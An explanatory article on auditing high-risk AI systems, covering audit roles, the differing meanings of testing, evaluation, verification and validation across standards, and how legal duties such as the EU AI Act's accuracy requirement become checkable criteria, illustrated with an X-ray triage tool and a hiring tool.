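# Testing, Evaluation, Verification and Validation in Audits of High-Risk AI Systems

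## What an audit of an AI system is

An audit of an AI system is a systematic examination of the system, or of the organisation behind it, against criteria stated in advance. The auditor gathers evidence, compares it with the criteria and reports the result to someone entitled to rely on it. Hospitals, banks and regulators want these reports because, like shareholders who want audited accounts, they depend on something they cannot easily inspect themselves.

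Auditing is far older than AI. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, traces the word to the Latin *auditus*, "a hearing", which in Roman times meant an official examination of spoken accounts. Modern financial auditing dates from 1844, when the British Parliament passed a law requiring company directors to issue audited financial statements to investors. Safety auditing grew out of the dangerous workplaces of the Industrial Revolution. Since the 1950s, social scientists have also used "audit study" for a kind of field experiment. In a well-known one, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés that differed in the applicant's name, and the white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than the black-sounding ones. AI auditing borrows from all of these traditions, which partly explains why people disagree about what "audit" means. A financial auditor mostly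 produces comfort, as Mökander puts it, following the accounting scholar Michael Power, while a researcher testing for discrimination is usually trying to expose it.

### The parts and the sequence

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) by ISO, the worldwide federation of national standards bodies. ISO wrote the guidelines for audits of how organisations run themselves, but allows their use in other audits if the auditors have the right competence.

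Suppose a company sells software for ranking job applications, and an employer wants it checked. The software company is the provider of the system and the employer is its deployer. The *auditor* conducts the audit, sometimes with a technical expert who advises but does not act as an auditor. The software company is the *auditee*, the organisation being audited, and its ranking software is the *object*. The *criteria* are the requirements against which the auditor compares the evidence. *Evidence* means records, statements of fact or other verifiable information relevant to the criteria, and a *finding* is the result of that comparison. The *reader* here is the employer, which is also what ISO calls the audit client because it asked for the audit. The client and the reader can be different people. For example, a company may commission an audit of itself to show the report to a regulator.

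The auditor and the client first agree on the scope of the audit, including which parts of the organisation, which activities and which period it covers. For software, they also need to specify the version, since a later one may behave differently. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) places a search for possible harms at this stage, because an auditor has to know who might be harmed, and how, before deciding where to look.

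**Criteria** can come from a law, a contract, an industry standard or the company's own policies. Birhane and colleagues note that they vary widely in precision, from named ethical principles to numerical thresholds such as the four-fifths rule in hiring, under which no group's selection rate should fall below 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. In *Assessing AI*, a report from the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, Bogen (2025) recommends that evaluators define the acceptable range before they run a test. Otherwise they can pick a threshold that the system happens to pass.

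Auditors gather evidence by reading documents, interviewing staff and examining the system through testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). The 2018 edition of the ISO guidelines explained that an audit has limited time and resources, so auditors work from samples, and the quality of the sampling limits how much confidence the conclusion deserves. Auditors also depend on what the auditee has kept. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) uses "auditability" for a system's capacity to be independently assessed, which requires such things as documentation, traceable data and access to logs.

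**Findings.** If the software shortlists 400 of 1,000 male applicants and 280 of 1,000 female applicants, the selection rates are 40% and 28%. Their ratio is 0.70, which is below the four-fifths rule's minimum of 0.80. The auditor records this as a nonconformity, or as non-compliance if the criterion is a legal requirement. Findings may also include risks and good practice. The auditor then weighs all the findings against the purpose of the audit to reach an overall conclusion.

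**Report.** The auditor writes up the conclusion and sends it to the intended recipients. Some laws prescribe the form of the verdict. According to Bogen, the EU's Digital Services Act requires auditors of very large online platforms to choose between "positive", "positive with comments" and "negative".

**Follow-up.** Somebody has to check whether the auditee fixed the problems the auditor found. The same EU law requires any report that is not fully positive to suggest improvements and set a time for making them. In the hiring example, the provider might retrain its ranking model, and the auditor would then repeat the calculation on the new version.

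### Who audits

ISO classifies audits by the auditor's relationship to the organisation being audited. In a first-party audit, the organisation examines itself or has someone do so on its behalf. In a second-party audit, a party with an interest in the organisation, typically a customer, examines it. The employer would conduct a second-party audit if it sent its own staff to examine the software company. In a third-party audit, an independent body, such as a certification firm or government authority, examines the organisation.

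Other writers use the same terms differently, which matters to anyone reading a claim of "third-party" review. If a software company pays a certification firm to examine its product, the audit is third-party under ISO's scheme. Under Bogen's it would usually be second-party, because a contract ties the reviewer to the company and the hope of further work may soften the findings. Birhane and colleagues call any auditor with a contractual relationship to the target "internal". They reserve "external" for auditors without one, often researchers or advocates, who choose their own targets and usually struggle to get information. The sections that follow use "first-party" for an audit by the organisation itself, "second-party" for one by its customer and "third-party" for one by an outsider with no stake in the system. An auditor paid by the organisation it audits may not fit this definition of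 "third-party", even if the report uses that label.

### What the auditor examines

An audit can have three objects: the organisation's processes, the technical system, and the system's effects on people.

In a process audit, the auditor examines how the provider governs its work, including its quality management system, which is the set of documented policies and procedures it uses to control design, testing and maintenance. The auditor typically asks how the provider assembles its training data, looks for a system's limitations before release and monitors the system afterwards.

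A system audit examines the technology. The auditor may read the source code, or feed the system inputs and record the outputs. The second method often needs no cooperation from the provider, so it appeals to outside auditors. Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 study, which Mökander cites, found that systems that classify faces by gender were significantly more accurate for lighter-skinned men than for darker-skinned women.

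An impact audit examines what kinds of effects a system has, how severe they are and how common. Output tests alone cannot establish this because people may use the outputs differently. For example, recruiters may follow a ranking of candidates blindly or ignore it. Birhane and colleagues give the example of researchers who examined child-welfare algorithms by holding workshops with front-line workers and affected families. Bogen warns that measurements of a model on its own are often only weakly related to what later happens to people.

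Mökander makes a good case for combining process and system audits. A test can show that software ranks women lower without showing why. The cause may be unrepresentative training data or a poor testing procedure, which an auditor finds by examining how the company works. But good procedures are weak evidence of how the finished product treats a particular applicant.

### "High-risk" and "accountable"

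"High-risk" is a legal category for AI systems that face stricter duties because of what people use them for, not because of a measurement of how dangerous each one is. In the EU, the category is defined by the AI Act, the Union's general law on AI. The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out two routes into it. The first covers AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, where product law already requires an outside assessment, as with some medical devices. The second is a list of uses, with exemptions for systems that pose no significant risk. The list, on the Future of Life Institute's *Annex III* page, includes software that filters job applications, assesses creditworthiness or watches for cheating in exams. The category follows use so closely that the credit entry excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. According to the Future of Life Institute's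 *Article 6* page, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for the products.

Accountability here means having to answer to someone who can impose consequences. This follows Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, which describes a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a "forum", the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* separates this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, the sense used to praise an organisation for behaving responsibly. An audit report can give a forum facts to ask about, but the software company is accountable only if a regulator, court or customer has the power to act on those facts.

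### Rival definitions

Birhane and colleagues define an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against articulated expectations, with accountability as its explicit or implicit objective. Independent means separate from the engineering team, so a company's own staff can conduct an audit if they did not build the system or if the audit process is distinct from the engineering process. The definition excludes much research, including papers that measure fairness in the abstract and studies of models that the researchers trained for the purpose. It also covers work that was never called an audit.

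*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes audits from assurance. In its usage, an audit concerns a system's outcomes, mostly takes place after deployment, and is punitive in the sense that it determines what is wrong and which rules the system breaks. Assurance covers processes as well as outcomes, continues throughout the system's life, and is constructive, because assessors work with the people involved to reduce risks. An audit is one large element of assurance. The paper takes the distinction from business accounting, where, by its account, an audit checks a company's statements and records, and assurance also examines how the company produces them.

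The distinction between a single inspection and continuing work is useful, because a clean result in March is weak evidence about a system that its provider updates in June. But limiting the word "audit" to the single inspection fits existing practice less well. ISO audits mostly examine processes, and many are internal checks meant to bring improvement. According to Mökander, financial auditors have assessed processes and advised management since the 1980s. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which covers the safety and security practices of leading AI companies, treats continuous, organisation-wide assurance as part of auditing. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that others use "audit" more broadly, and say they chose "assurance" to stress improvement rather than inspection after a failure.

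Bogen places assessments on a spectrum rather than drawing a single boundary. She starts with their purpose, which may be to inform people about a system, evaluate whether it or its safeguards are adequate, communicate the results, or change somebody's behaviour. Assessments also vary in scope, which she divides into four bands, and in independence.

| Scope | What the assessor looks for | Example |
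|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Any harm, including unforeseen ones | Interviews with communities that the system may affect |
| Structured | Harms within a set taxonomy | A human rights impact assessment |
| Focused | One harm, or one procedural requirement | A study of a system's effect on elections |
| Specific | One harm, by a defined metric or requirement | The ratio of selection rates in a hiring tool |

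Narrow assessments are easier to compare and more likely to lead to action, but they miss whatever the metric doesn't measure. Broad assessments can reveal unexpected results, but companies can more easily dismiss them as lacking rigour.

An audit is more independent when the auditee has less control over the choice of systems, the questions and the publication of results. Audits in the middle of this range can still differ widely, as two audits of hiring software show. HireVue hired the auditing firm ORCAA and released the report only under a legal agreement. The report did not state how much HireVue had influenced the presentation of the findings. Academic researchers who audited the firm pymetrics published their contract, protocol and budget. They were paid through a research grant to their university before they delivered results, and the contract barred the company from editing or withholding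 findings except to protect proprietary information. Other scholars still criticised them for an apparent conflict of interest, but readers have much better grounds for trusting the pymetrics audit, a difference that the label "independent" would not reveal.

In the following sections, "audit" means, as at the start, a systematic examination against stated criteria, based on evidence and reported to someone entitled to rely on it. The term includes process audits and audits by a company's own staff, as it does for ISO. An audit need not have the purpose that Birhane and colleagues require, because a company may commission one mainly to reassure its customers, and whether such an audit makes the company answerable to anyone has to be established with evidence. Exploratory work without criteria is not an audit, though it often helps an auditor decide which criteria to set. "Assurance" means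 justified confidence that a claim about a system is true, together with the work that produces that confidence. An audit is one way to produce it.

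## How testing, evaluation, verification and validation differ

Several professions have given the four words in TEVV their own technical meanings, and these conflict. When an audit report states that a provider "validated" its system, the reader cannot tell from that word alone whether the provider tried the system in a hospital, ran it on stored data or had somebody review the design.

In July 2025, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, published its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing*, an outline for a future international standard covering every sector. The draft arranges the terms testing, evaluation, verification and validation in a hierarchy.

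### The definitions in NIST's outline

Evaluation is the broad concept. It means using a documented method to determine whether, or how far, something meets documented criteria. The result may be a number or a judgement in words. NIST's examples are an organisation comparing software vendors and an assessor checking whether an AI system conforms to a standard, so most of what an auditor does with a system counts as evaluation.

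Verification and validation are evaluations with particular goals. The goal of verification is to ensure that what the developers produced meets the specification they started from. The goal of validation is to ensure that the finished product meets the requirements of its intended use. NIST takes both definitions from ISO 9000, the international standards on quality management.

Testing is one method of evaluation. NIST's definition, based on the ISO/IEC 17000 family of conformity assessment standards, requires the tester to determine one or more measurable characteristics by following a specified, repeatable procedure. Scoring a system on a fixed set of inputs is a test, and so is sending it many queries at once to see how it performs under load. Interviewing its users is not a test, though it can be a sound way to evaluate the system.

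One piece of work can be both testing and verification, because testing is a method and verification is a goal. The same test result can also serve validation if the evaluator compares it with what users need instead of with the specification, so the four terms don't name four stages of a project.

| Activity | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|
| Evaluation | Documented criteria and a documented method |
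| Testing | A measurable characteristic, a repeatable procedure and suitable inputs |
| Verification | The specification, and access to the design or product |
| Validation | Knowledge of the intended use, the setting and the user's own requirements |

Verification and validation usually require information from different organisations. NIST points out that a model's developer knows it deeply but is unlikely to know how resellers, service providers and end users will use it. The end user knows the setting but lacks the developer's technical insight. An auditor can get most of the information for verification from the provider, but will have to get much of the information for validation from the deployer.

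A specification is useful for verification only if it is precise enough to check a system against. Evaluators have to *operationalise* each requirement, which means turning it into something they can observe or measure, and they can do this badly. NIST gives the example of an organisation that wants a secure system but treats security as a property of the model alone. Its findings would leave out the infrastructure the model runs on, so they would not describe the security of the system. Evaluators cannot operationalise every requirement. They can leave a concept such as user satisfaction abstract and ask about it in a survey, but this usually makes the results less precise and reliable.

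### An X-ray tool that passes verification and fails validation

Suppose a company builds a tool that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and alerts a doctor, who can then see those patients first. The specification requires the tool to detect at least 85% of collapsed lungs and to send each alert within 60 seconds of receiving the image. It also states that the images will come from fixed X-ray machines, with the patient standing up.

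An auditor tests the tool on 500 stored images that meet these conditions. A panel of radiologists has found a collapsed lung in 200 of them. So far the test has produced only measurements. The tool flags 180 of the 200, or 90%, and the slowest alert takes 41 seconds.

To verify the tool, the auditor compares the measurements with the specification. The detection rate is above 85% and the slowest alert is within the limit, so the tool passes, leaving aside the uncertainty of a 200-case sample. The auditor could add other kinds of evidence, for example by checking the code that sends the alerts for anything that could delay or block one.

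Then a hospital installs the tool in its emergency department to help doctors treat collapsed lungs sooner. Many of the patients are too ill to stand, so staff X-ray them lying down, using a portable scanner. Lying down shifts the escaped air to a different part of the chest and often makes the signs harder to see. Over three months, 50 patients X-rayed this way have a collapsed lung, and the tool flags 32 of them, or 64%. All 32 alerts go out within 60 seconds, but they appear on a screen in an office that is empty at night, and staff open only 16 of them in time to act. The tool fails validation because it has helped with only 16 of the 50 patients, or 32%.

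The verification result is still correct. The tool does what its specification requires, but the specification does not fit this hospital. The two faults also need different remedies. The provider could retrain the model on images from portable scanners and extend the specification to cover them. Retraining would not get the alerts read, but the hospital could fix that by sending them to the phone of the doctor on duty.

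An auditor has to read the conditions attached to the 85% as closely as the number itself. If the specification had required the tool to detect 85% of collapsed lungs on any chest X-ray, the result from the portable scanners would also have been evidence of a verification failure, and the provider might have been in breach of its contract.

A system can also fail verification and pass validation. If the alerts took 75 seconds but reached doctors who responded within minutes, the hospital might be satisfied. The auditor would still record a nonconformity with the 60-second limit.

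All of this work is evaluation, including the parts that involve no testing. For instance, the auditor would probably interview the night shift to find out why staff missed the alerts.

### Conflicting meanings in other fields

In machine learning, a "validation set" is data that developers keep out of training and use to compare versions of a model. Suppose the X-ray company trains ten versions, scores each on the same 1,000 images and keeps the best. The winning score is likely to overstate the model's performance, because the company chose the version that happened to do well on those images. For a fairer estimate, developers use a "test set" that played no part in the choice. If the company reports "91% on validation", an auditor may mistake a by-product of development for evidence that the tool works in hospitals. Medical researchers often use "validation set" for the final, untouched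 data, so the auditor should ask what the developers did with the images, whatever the label. NIST discusses a similar overlap, in the phrases "test data" and "test time", and considers it harmless as long as readers can tell the meanings apart, which readers of an audit file often can't.

Banks use "model validation" much more broadly, to cover both verification and validation in NIST's sense. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, defined it as the work of verifying that models perform as expected, in line with their design objectives and business uses. This work covers the theory behind a model, continuing checks on its performance, and comparison of its predictions with actual outcomes. Bankers also expect people independent of the developers to do it, which NIST's definition does not require. A software firm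 that has tried its credit model with a few pilot customers can therefore honestly tell a bank that it validated the model, and the bank's auditor may then record an independent review that never took place.

In medicine, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, distinguishes two kinds of validation for software. Analytical validation establishes whether the software correctly processes its input into accurate output, which is close to verification as NIST defines it. Clinical validation establishes whether the output is meaningful for the intended patients and condition. A company can often do this by comparing the software's output on archived X-rays with the diagnoses that doctors eventually reached. Such a study cannot show whether staff read the tool's alerts, so the term "clinically validated" may mislead an auditor who takes it to mean that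 the tool was tested on a ward. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Comments to NIST on Proposed AI Standard* (2025) notes that regulators and others in healthcare may also say "validation" where NIST and ISO/IEC would say "evaluation". The college, which represents more than 40,000 physicians and medical physicists, asked NIST to add examples that show the difference.

Engineers often work from IEEE 1012, a standard on verification and validation from the professional association IEEE. It applies verification to every phase of development, to check that each phase's products satisfy the conditions set at its start. At the X-ray company, reviewers might verify the design by confirming that it includes an alert function with a 60-second limit, though there may be no working tool to time yet. An auditor who finds "alert function: verified" in the file therefore needs to know which phase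 the entry refers to. IEEE 1012 also lists evaluation and testing side by side, as activities within verification and validation, so NIST's hierarchy departs from an established engineering usage.

Unlike all of these, ISO/IEC 17029 is about claims. It sets requirements for bodies that verify or validate what an organisation asserts, for example about its greenhouse gas emissions. Verification confirms that claims about what has already happened are true, while validation confirms that claims about an intended future use or a projected outcome are plausible. If the X-ray company claims that its tool found 180 of 200 collapsed lungs in a test, such a body can verify this from the records. If the company claims that the tool will cut waiting times by 20 minutes, the body can validate this by examining the assumptions behind it. A hospital could easily mistake the validated claim for evidence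 that the tool has already worked somewhere.

Defence engineers use the term "test and evaluation, verification and validation". *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) describes verification in this context as ensuring that a system meets its safety specifications, and validation as confirming that it fulfils its purpose in its operational environment without unacceptable risk. This is close to NIST's usage. But the paper later pairs validation with functionality and verification with safety, which could mislead if taken literally. For example, the unread alerts in the hospital are a safety problem, but verification would not find them because no safety specification mentions the night shift.

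"Verification" can also have the narrower meaning of *formal* verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a system has a certain property for every input in a defined range. NIST notes that this is generally not achievable for large models. That limitation does not excuse a provider from verification altogether, since the auditor in the example verified the X-ray tool without a mathematical proof.

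### ISO/IEC 42119 and the newer drafts

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which sets standards for electrical technology, are jointly writing a series on AI testing, numbered 42119. *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026), by the certification company SGS, lists data quality and model testing among the series' topics. Part 2, *Overview of testing AI systems* (ISO/IEC, 2025), came out in November 2025. It applies an existing set of software-testing standards to AI, and testers choose their techniques according to the system's risks. Its catalogue entry recommends it for producing standardised test records to support audits, and also lists a part on red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. NIST identifies "red teaming" as another term that people use inconsistently, both within AI and between AI and other fields.

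Part 3, on verification and validation, is where the conflict with NIST lies. In the final draft of July 2025, ISO/IEC (2025) agree with NIST about the two goals. People verify a system against its specifications, and validate it to determine whether it meets the needs of end users and organisations. But the draft is mainly about what it terms "verification and validation analysis", which consists of three kinds of work:

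- formal methods, meaning mathematical proof and related techniques, which developers can use from early in a project
- simulation, for example of an autonomous vehicle in varied traffic, which has to wait for a prototype
- evaluation, which includes statistical analysis, benchmarking and assessments of how well people can understand a system's behaviour.

This analysis "complements but does not involve testing", according to the draft. Evaluation is therefore one branch of verification and validation, and testing is on a different branch. NIST instead places evaluation at the top, with testing, verification and validation beneath it.

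The difference matters when a contract uses these words. Suppose a hospital requires "evaluation" of the X-ray tool, and the provider submits the results of the test on 500 images. Under NIST's definitions, the provider has complied, because a test is a form of evaluation. Under the ISO/IEC draft's definitions, the hospital could reply that it had asked for something in addition to testing. Benchmarking is particularly hard to classify, because NIST gives scoring a system on a specified dataset as an example of a test, while the summary of the ISO/IEC draft lists benchmarking as a method of evaluation.

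ISO/IEC acknowledge one of the other conflicts in the introduction to Part 3, where they warn that ISO/IEC 17029 uses a similar phrase, with "validation" first, but has a different audience and scope.

Neither side's text is final. The July 2025 draft of Part 3 went to a vote that closed in September, and it returned to the committee in October. A second final draft, which ISO/IEC (2026) registered on 6 February, still covers formal methods, simulation and evaluation. NIST's project is further behind. Its project lead, Dunietz, reported in the 2026 slides *AI Standards Zero Drafts* that staff were working on concrete text, but at the end of July NIST still listed only the outline. NIST intends to offer its text, through the US national committee, to the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI, which is also preparing Part 3. If the subcommittee takes up the proposal, its members will have to reconcile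 the two hierarchies or publish both.

A separate NIST draft from August 2026, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST AI 200-2), sets out a four-stage method by which an organisation designs an assessment around its own objectives. NIST's summary presents TEVV as a single activity intended to provide evidence that systems can meet an organisation's goals while minimising negative impacts. It describes the systems being assessed as "tested" throughout, which is looser than the strict definition in the 2025 outline. NIST invited comments on the draft until 6 October and listed the definitions of the four terms as the first topic, so it evidently does not regard them as settled.

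In *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, the consultant Larry Marks (2026) concludes from the draft that an organisation should ask whether the evaluation told it what it needed to know about the system in its intended use, rather than aim to show that the system has "passed TEVV". The definitions support him, because a system passes verification against a particular specification, or validation for a particular use, not TEVV as a whole.

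The following sections use NIST's hierarchy, in which evaluation is the broad term. The hierarchy separates goals from methods, which helps auditors work out what a test result is evidence for.

### Whether TEVV is too narrow

Hugging Face (2025), which hosts more than two million public AI models, objected that NIST had framed evaluation only in terms of TEVV. It considers TEVV one of many approaches, alongside benchmarking, adversarial safety evaluation, measurement of underlying abilities, exploratory searches for unexpected behaviour, and studies of a system's real-world impact.

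Part of this disagreement is about what TEVV means. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025) also treats TEVV as one approach among several, a tradition derived from formal software verification. Researchers in this tradition look for bounds or guarantees on how a system will perform, often in fields such as autonomous driving. The paper found this approach to be among the least common at recent AI venues. One reason it gives is that TEVV requires a deep understanding of how a system works, which people often lack for general-purpose AI. NIST's version of TEVV is far broader. It allows user surveys, interviews and probabilistic results, and it includes benchmarking as a form of testing.

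Two of Hugging Face's examples are harder to classify. Exploratory work has no criteria yet, so it is neither evaluation in NIST's sense nor part of an audit. Impact studies fit only partly under validation, because validation concerns the requirements of the intended use. If the hospital solves both its problems and the X-ray tool gets patients with collapsed lungs to a doctor sooner, patients with other urgent conditions may wait longer as a result. Validation would detect this only if the hospital's requirements covered those patients.

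Another difficulty is writing requirements for general-purpose systems such as large language models. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) contrasts them with a classifier that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays. Nobody can formally verify the classifier either, but its inputs and outputs are tightly constrained and its risks are well understood, so its requirements are relatively easy to write. A general-purpose model accepts almost any input, and its developers may not know in advance what it can do. The forum, an industry-supported nonprofit, asked NIST for separate guidance on such models.

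The forum's members have an interest in rules written for their own products, but the contrast is fair and also relevant to high-risk uses. A company that builds a hiring tool on a language model can specify what the tool should do with a job application, but will find it much harder to list everything the model might do with an unusual one. The forum also asked NIST to treat models and systems separately, because developers add safeguards to a model before they deploy it and some risks appear only in a particular application. A test of the underlying language model would therefore be weak evidence about the hiring tool.

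Another gap is monitoring after deployment. The American College of Radiology complained that NIST's outline gives it too little attention and concentrates on checks before deployment. NIST does state that evaluation results are time-bound, since both an AI system and its surroundings can change. If the hospital in the example bought new portable scanners, it would have to validate the X-ray tool again, even if the provider had not changed the tool's code.

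## Turning legal requirements into criteria that can be checked

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". Suppose two auditors apply this to the X-ray tool from the previous section, which flagged 180 of 200 collapsed lungs in stored images. One considers 90% appropriate because the tool gets many patients to a doctor sooner. The other thinks 90% is too low because the tool misses one collapsed lung in ten. They agree on the evidence, but the wording of the law doesn't settle which of them is right, so neither has a firm basis for a finding.

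The surrounding text narrows the duty only a little. The Act's preamble ties the level to the system's intended purpose, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 74* page. The European Commission's *Article 15* page adds that the instructions for use must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used. RGPD's *Article 15* page reproduces a further paragraph, which directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. None of these passages contains a number. The *Article 15* page from Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, separates an auditor's yes-or-no questions, such as whether the provider has documented the system's accuracy, from those that need judgement in context, such as whether the accuracy thresholds suit the intended use.

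### From duty to pass rule

To reach a finding, somebody has to decide which property the duty protects, how to measure it, what result is good enough, what evidence counts and how to combine the results. For the X-ray tool, the chain might look like this:

| Step | Decision |
|---|---|
| Legal duty | An appropriate level of accuracy for the intended purpose |
| Property | The tool alerts doctors to collapsed lungs without swamping them with false alarms |
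| Measure | The share of collapsed lungs it flags, and the share of other images it flags by mistake |
| Threshold | At least 85% of collapsed lungs, and at most 10% of other images |
| Evidence | Results on emergency X-rays from fixed and portable scanners, which a panel of radiologists has also read |
| Pass rule | The tool meets both thresholds on each type of scanner |

The chain has two measures instead of one because the share of images classified correctly, the obvious measure of accuracy, can be higher for a useless tool than for a useful one. Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 X-rays and 100 of them show a collapsed lung. A tool that flags 90 of the 100, and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, classifies 9,000 images correctly, or 90%. A tool that never flags anything classifies 9,900 correctly, or 99%, but misses every collapsed lung.

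A threshold can also be misleading, because a false alarm rate that sounds low can still produce many false alarms. At a rate of 10%, this hospital gets 990 false alarms alongside 90 genuine alerts. Doctors who get eleven false alarms for every real one may stop checking the alerts. The provider could reduce false alarms by having the tool flag only the clearest cases, but the tool would then miss more collapsed lungs. Whoever sets the two thresholds therefore decides how to divide the harm between patients whose condition goes unnoticed and patients who wait while doctors check false alarms.

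The pass rule matters as much as the threshold. If the threshold is 85% and the tool flags 360 of 400 collapsed lungs on images from fixed machines and 32 of 50 on images from portable scanners, it passes when the auditor pools the images, because its overall rate is 87%. It fails if the rule requires 85% on each type of scanner, because its rate on portable scanners is only 64%. The rule also has to account for chance. A tool that flags 175 of 200 collapsed lungs scores 87.5%, but in a sample that small its true rate could plausibly be as low as 82%. It would fail if the auditor required the lower end of the plausible range to reach 85%.

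### An audit built from criteria

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to turn a law into criteria and audit against them, called a "criterion audit" and modeled on financial auditing. Each criterion must be a condition that the auditor can observe or verify, and it must allow an unambiguous opinion from evidence that the auditor can realistically obtain. The criteria must also be public, so that readers know what a pass means. The researchers all work for BABL AI, a company that sells these audits and has used the method under New York City's law on automated hiring tools.

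The audit has five steps:

1. The auditor learns how the system works and which of the company's processes matter under the law, typically through a questionnaire or interviews.
2. The company submits documents for each criterion. The auditor reviews them, asks for more where necessary and forms a preliminary opinion.
3. The auditor checks that the evidence is true, for example by examining communication logs or watching staff repeat a bias calculation, and reaches a final opinion.
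4. The auditor publishes a report that gives the result for each criterion, the overall outcome and a formal opinion.
5. A certificate records whether the system passed or failed.

In this version of the method, the company tests its own system and the auditor judges the quality of the testing. Lam and colleagues also allow auditors to run the tests themselves, which may protect better against rubber-stamping. They prefer to have the company run the tests because it is more efficient, and because auditors who run the tests end up judging their own work. Their point about independence is reasonable, but the auditor then relies on the company's choice of data and tests, so the third step has to be demanding.

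There are 14 criteria for the hiring law: eight on the statistical comparison between groups, three on governance and three on risk assessment. Sub-criteria specify the evidence needed. For example, the company has to justify what it counts as a positive outcome for a candidate, since comparing interview rates may give a different answer from comparing hiring rates. It must also report the uncertainty in its results.

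In the first section's hiring example, the auditor recorded a nonconformity because women's selection rate was 0.70 of men's, below the threshold of 0.80. Under one of Lam and colleagues' sub-criteria, a ratio below 0.80 instead obliges the company to justify why the group is at a disadvantage, so the same software could pass if the auditor accepted the explanation. A reader who knows only that the company "passed" can't tell which rule the auditor applied.

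The law explicitly requires only the statistical comparison. Lam and colleagues added the criteria on governance and risk because they doubt that a company will do the comparison rigorously if nobody there is responsible for dealing with bias or has considered how it might arise. One added criterion requires the responsible person or committee to have influence over product changes. This is sensible, but a company that failed only on this point could fairly question whether anyone had the authority to add it.

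### A map of the AI Act

Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, turn the Act's duties for high-risk systems into 66 checks. They first group the duties under 11 headings. Seven, including human oversight and transparency, come from ethics guidelines by a European Commission expert group. The other four are quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. They then divide the headings into 48 narrower requirements and look for a recognised way to check each one. Their sources include ISO standards, data protection law and an auditors' manual from the professional association ISACA, with research papers where these are not specific enough.

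Buscemi and colleagues classify the checks by type and target. A check is either a *control*, which concerns governance, documents and procedures, or a *test*, which measures how something behaves. It can target the data, the model, the organisation's processes, the final product, or several of these. For example, confirming that an operator can take over from the system is a control on processes and the final product. Looking for groups that a dataset underrepresents is a test on data and processes.

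Sorting the checks this way helps an auditor notice what is missing from a file, such as any test of the final product. The framework labels 53 of its 66 checks as controls and only 13 as tests, so most of the list concerns what the organisation has set up rather than how well the system works.

The framework only partly turns the accuracy requirement into criteria that can be checked. Its requirement "Accuracy & Uncertainty" has a single check, on whether the model's confidence scores match its performance. If a model gives each of 100 X-rays a 30% chance of showing a collapsed lung, about 30 of them should show one. A model with this property is *calibrated*. Calibration helps a doctor interpret the scores, but it is not enough. If 1% of a hospital's X-rays show a collapsed lung, a model that gives every image a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell one patient from another.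 A separate check on technical documentation fills part of this gap by covering evidence of performance in relation to the intended purpose, but neither check has a threshold.

The framework's case study is a system that the Swedish vehicle manufacturer Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks on the networks inside vehicles. Some entries describe finished work, such as a stress test in simulated traffic, while others are instructions, such as one to provide a simpler fallback in case the model fails. The entry for calibration records that the performance metrics include confidence intervals and that engineers can adjust certain thresholds, but neither fact establishes that the confidence scores are right. Buscemi and colleagues present the framework as a common structure to which others can add metrics for their own sectors. An auditor can use it to avoid overlooking a duty, but still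 needs to write the criteria.

### The four stages of NIST AI 200-2

NIST's TEVV-Athlon framework starts from an organisation's own objectives rather than a law. Marks lists its four stages as "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure" and "synthesize and interrogate". The resulting assessment, called a TEVV-Athlon, consists of Events and Tools. According to NIST, these produce data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure.

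To use the method, a hospital with the X-ray tool might first state its objective, which is to treat collapsed lungs sooner, and then build the assessment. Detection by the tool and response by the staff could be two Blocks. A trial during night shifts could be an Event, and software that logs when staff open each alert could be a Tool. The hospital then runs the trial and collects the data. In the last stage, it asks what conclusions the results support, for example whether late treatment is mostly due to missed cases or to unread alerts.

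Such an assessment can draw on the kinds of data used in an earlier NIST pilot, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025), which included annotated dialogues and questionnaires for the testers. The pilot measured the validity of AI applications with "measurement trees", which combine detailed measurements into broader ones.

Marks considers flexibility one of the new method's strengths, since a fixed list of tests would suit few systems well. In a legal audit, this flexibility is a risk because an organisation that chooses its own objectives can omit a legal duty, or the interests of people outside the organisation, and still complete all four stages. The auditor would have to insist that the objectives include the duty from the start. Two hospitals may also design such different assessments that a regulator cannot compare their results.

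### Measures that miss the property

A measure has *construct validity* if it captures the property that the legal requirement concerns. Lam and colleagues describe a case in which a measure could lack it. A hiring tool displays its ranked candidates over several pages, and recruiters are much more likely to contact the people on the first page.

Suppose 50 men and 50 women apply, and the company counts a candidate as successful if the tool scores them above the median. 25 men and 25 women do so, which makes the ratio of their success rates 1.0, the best possible result. But the first page shows only ten candidates, eight men and two women. That is 16% of the men and 4% of the women, a ratio of 0.25. The company's measure is a poor guide to who gets contacted, which is what matters to the applicants.

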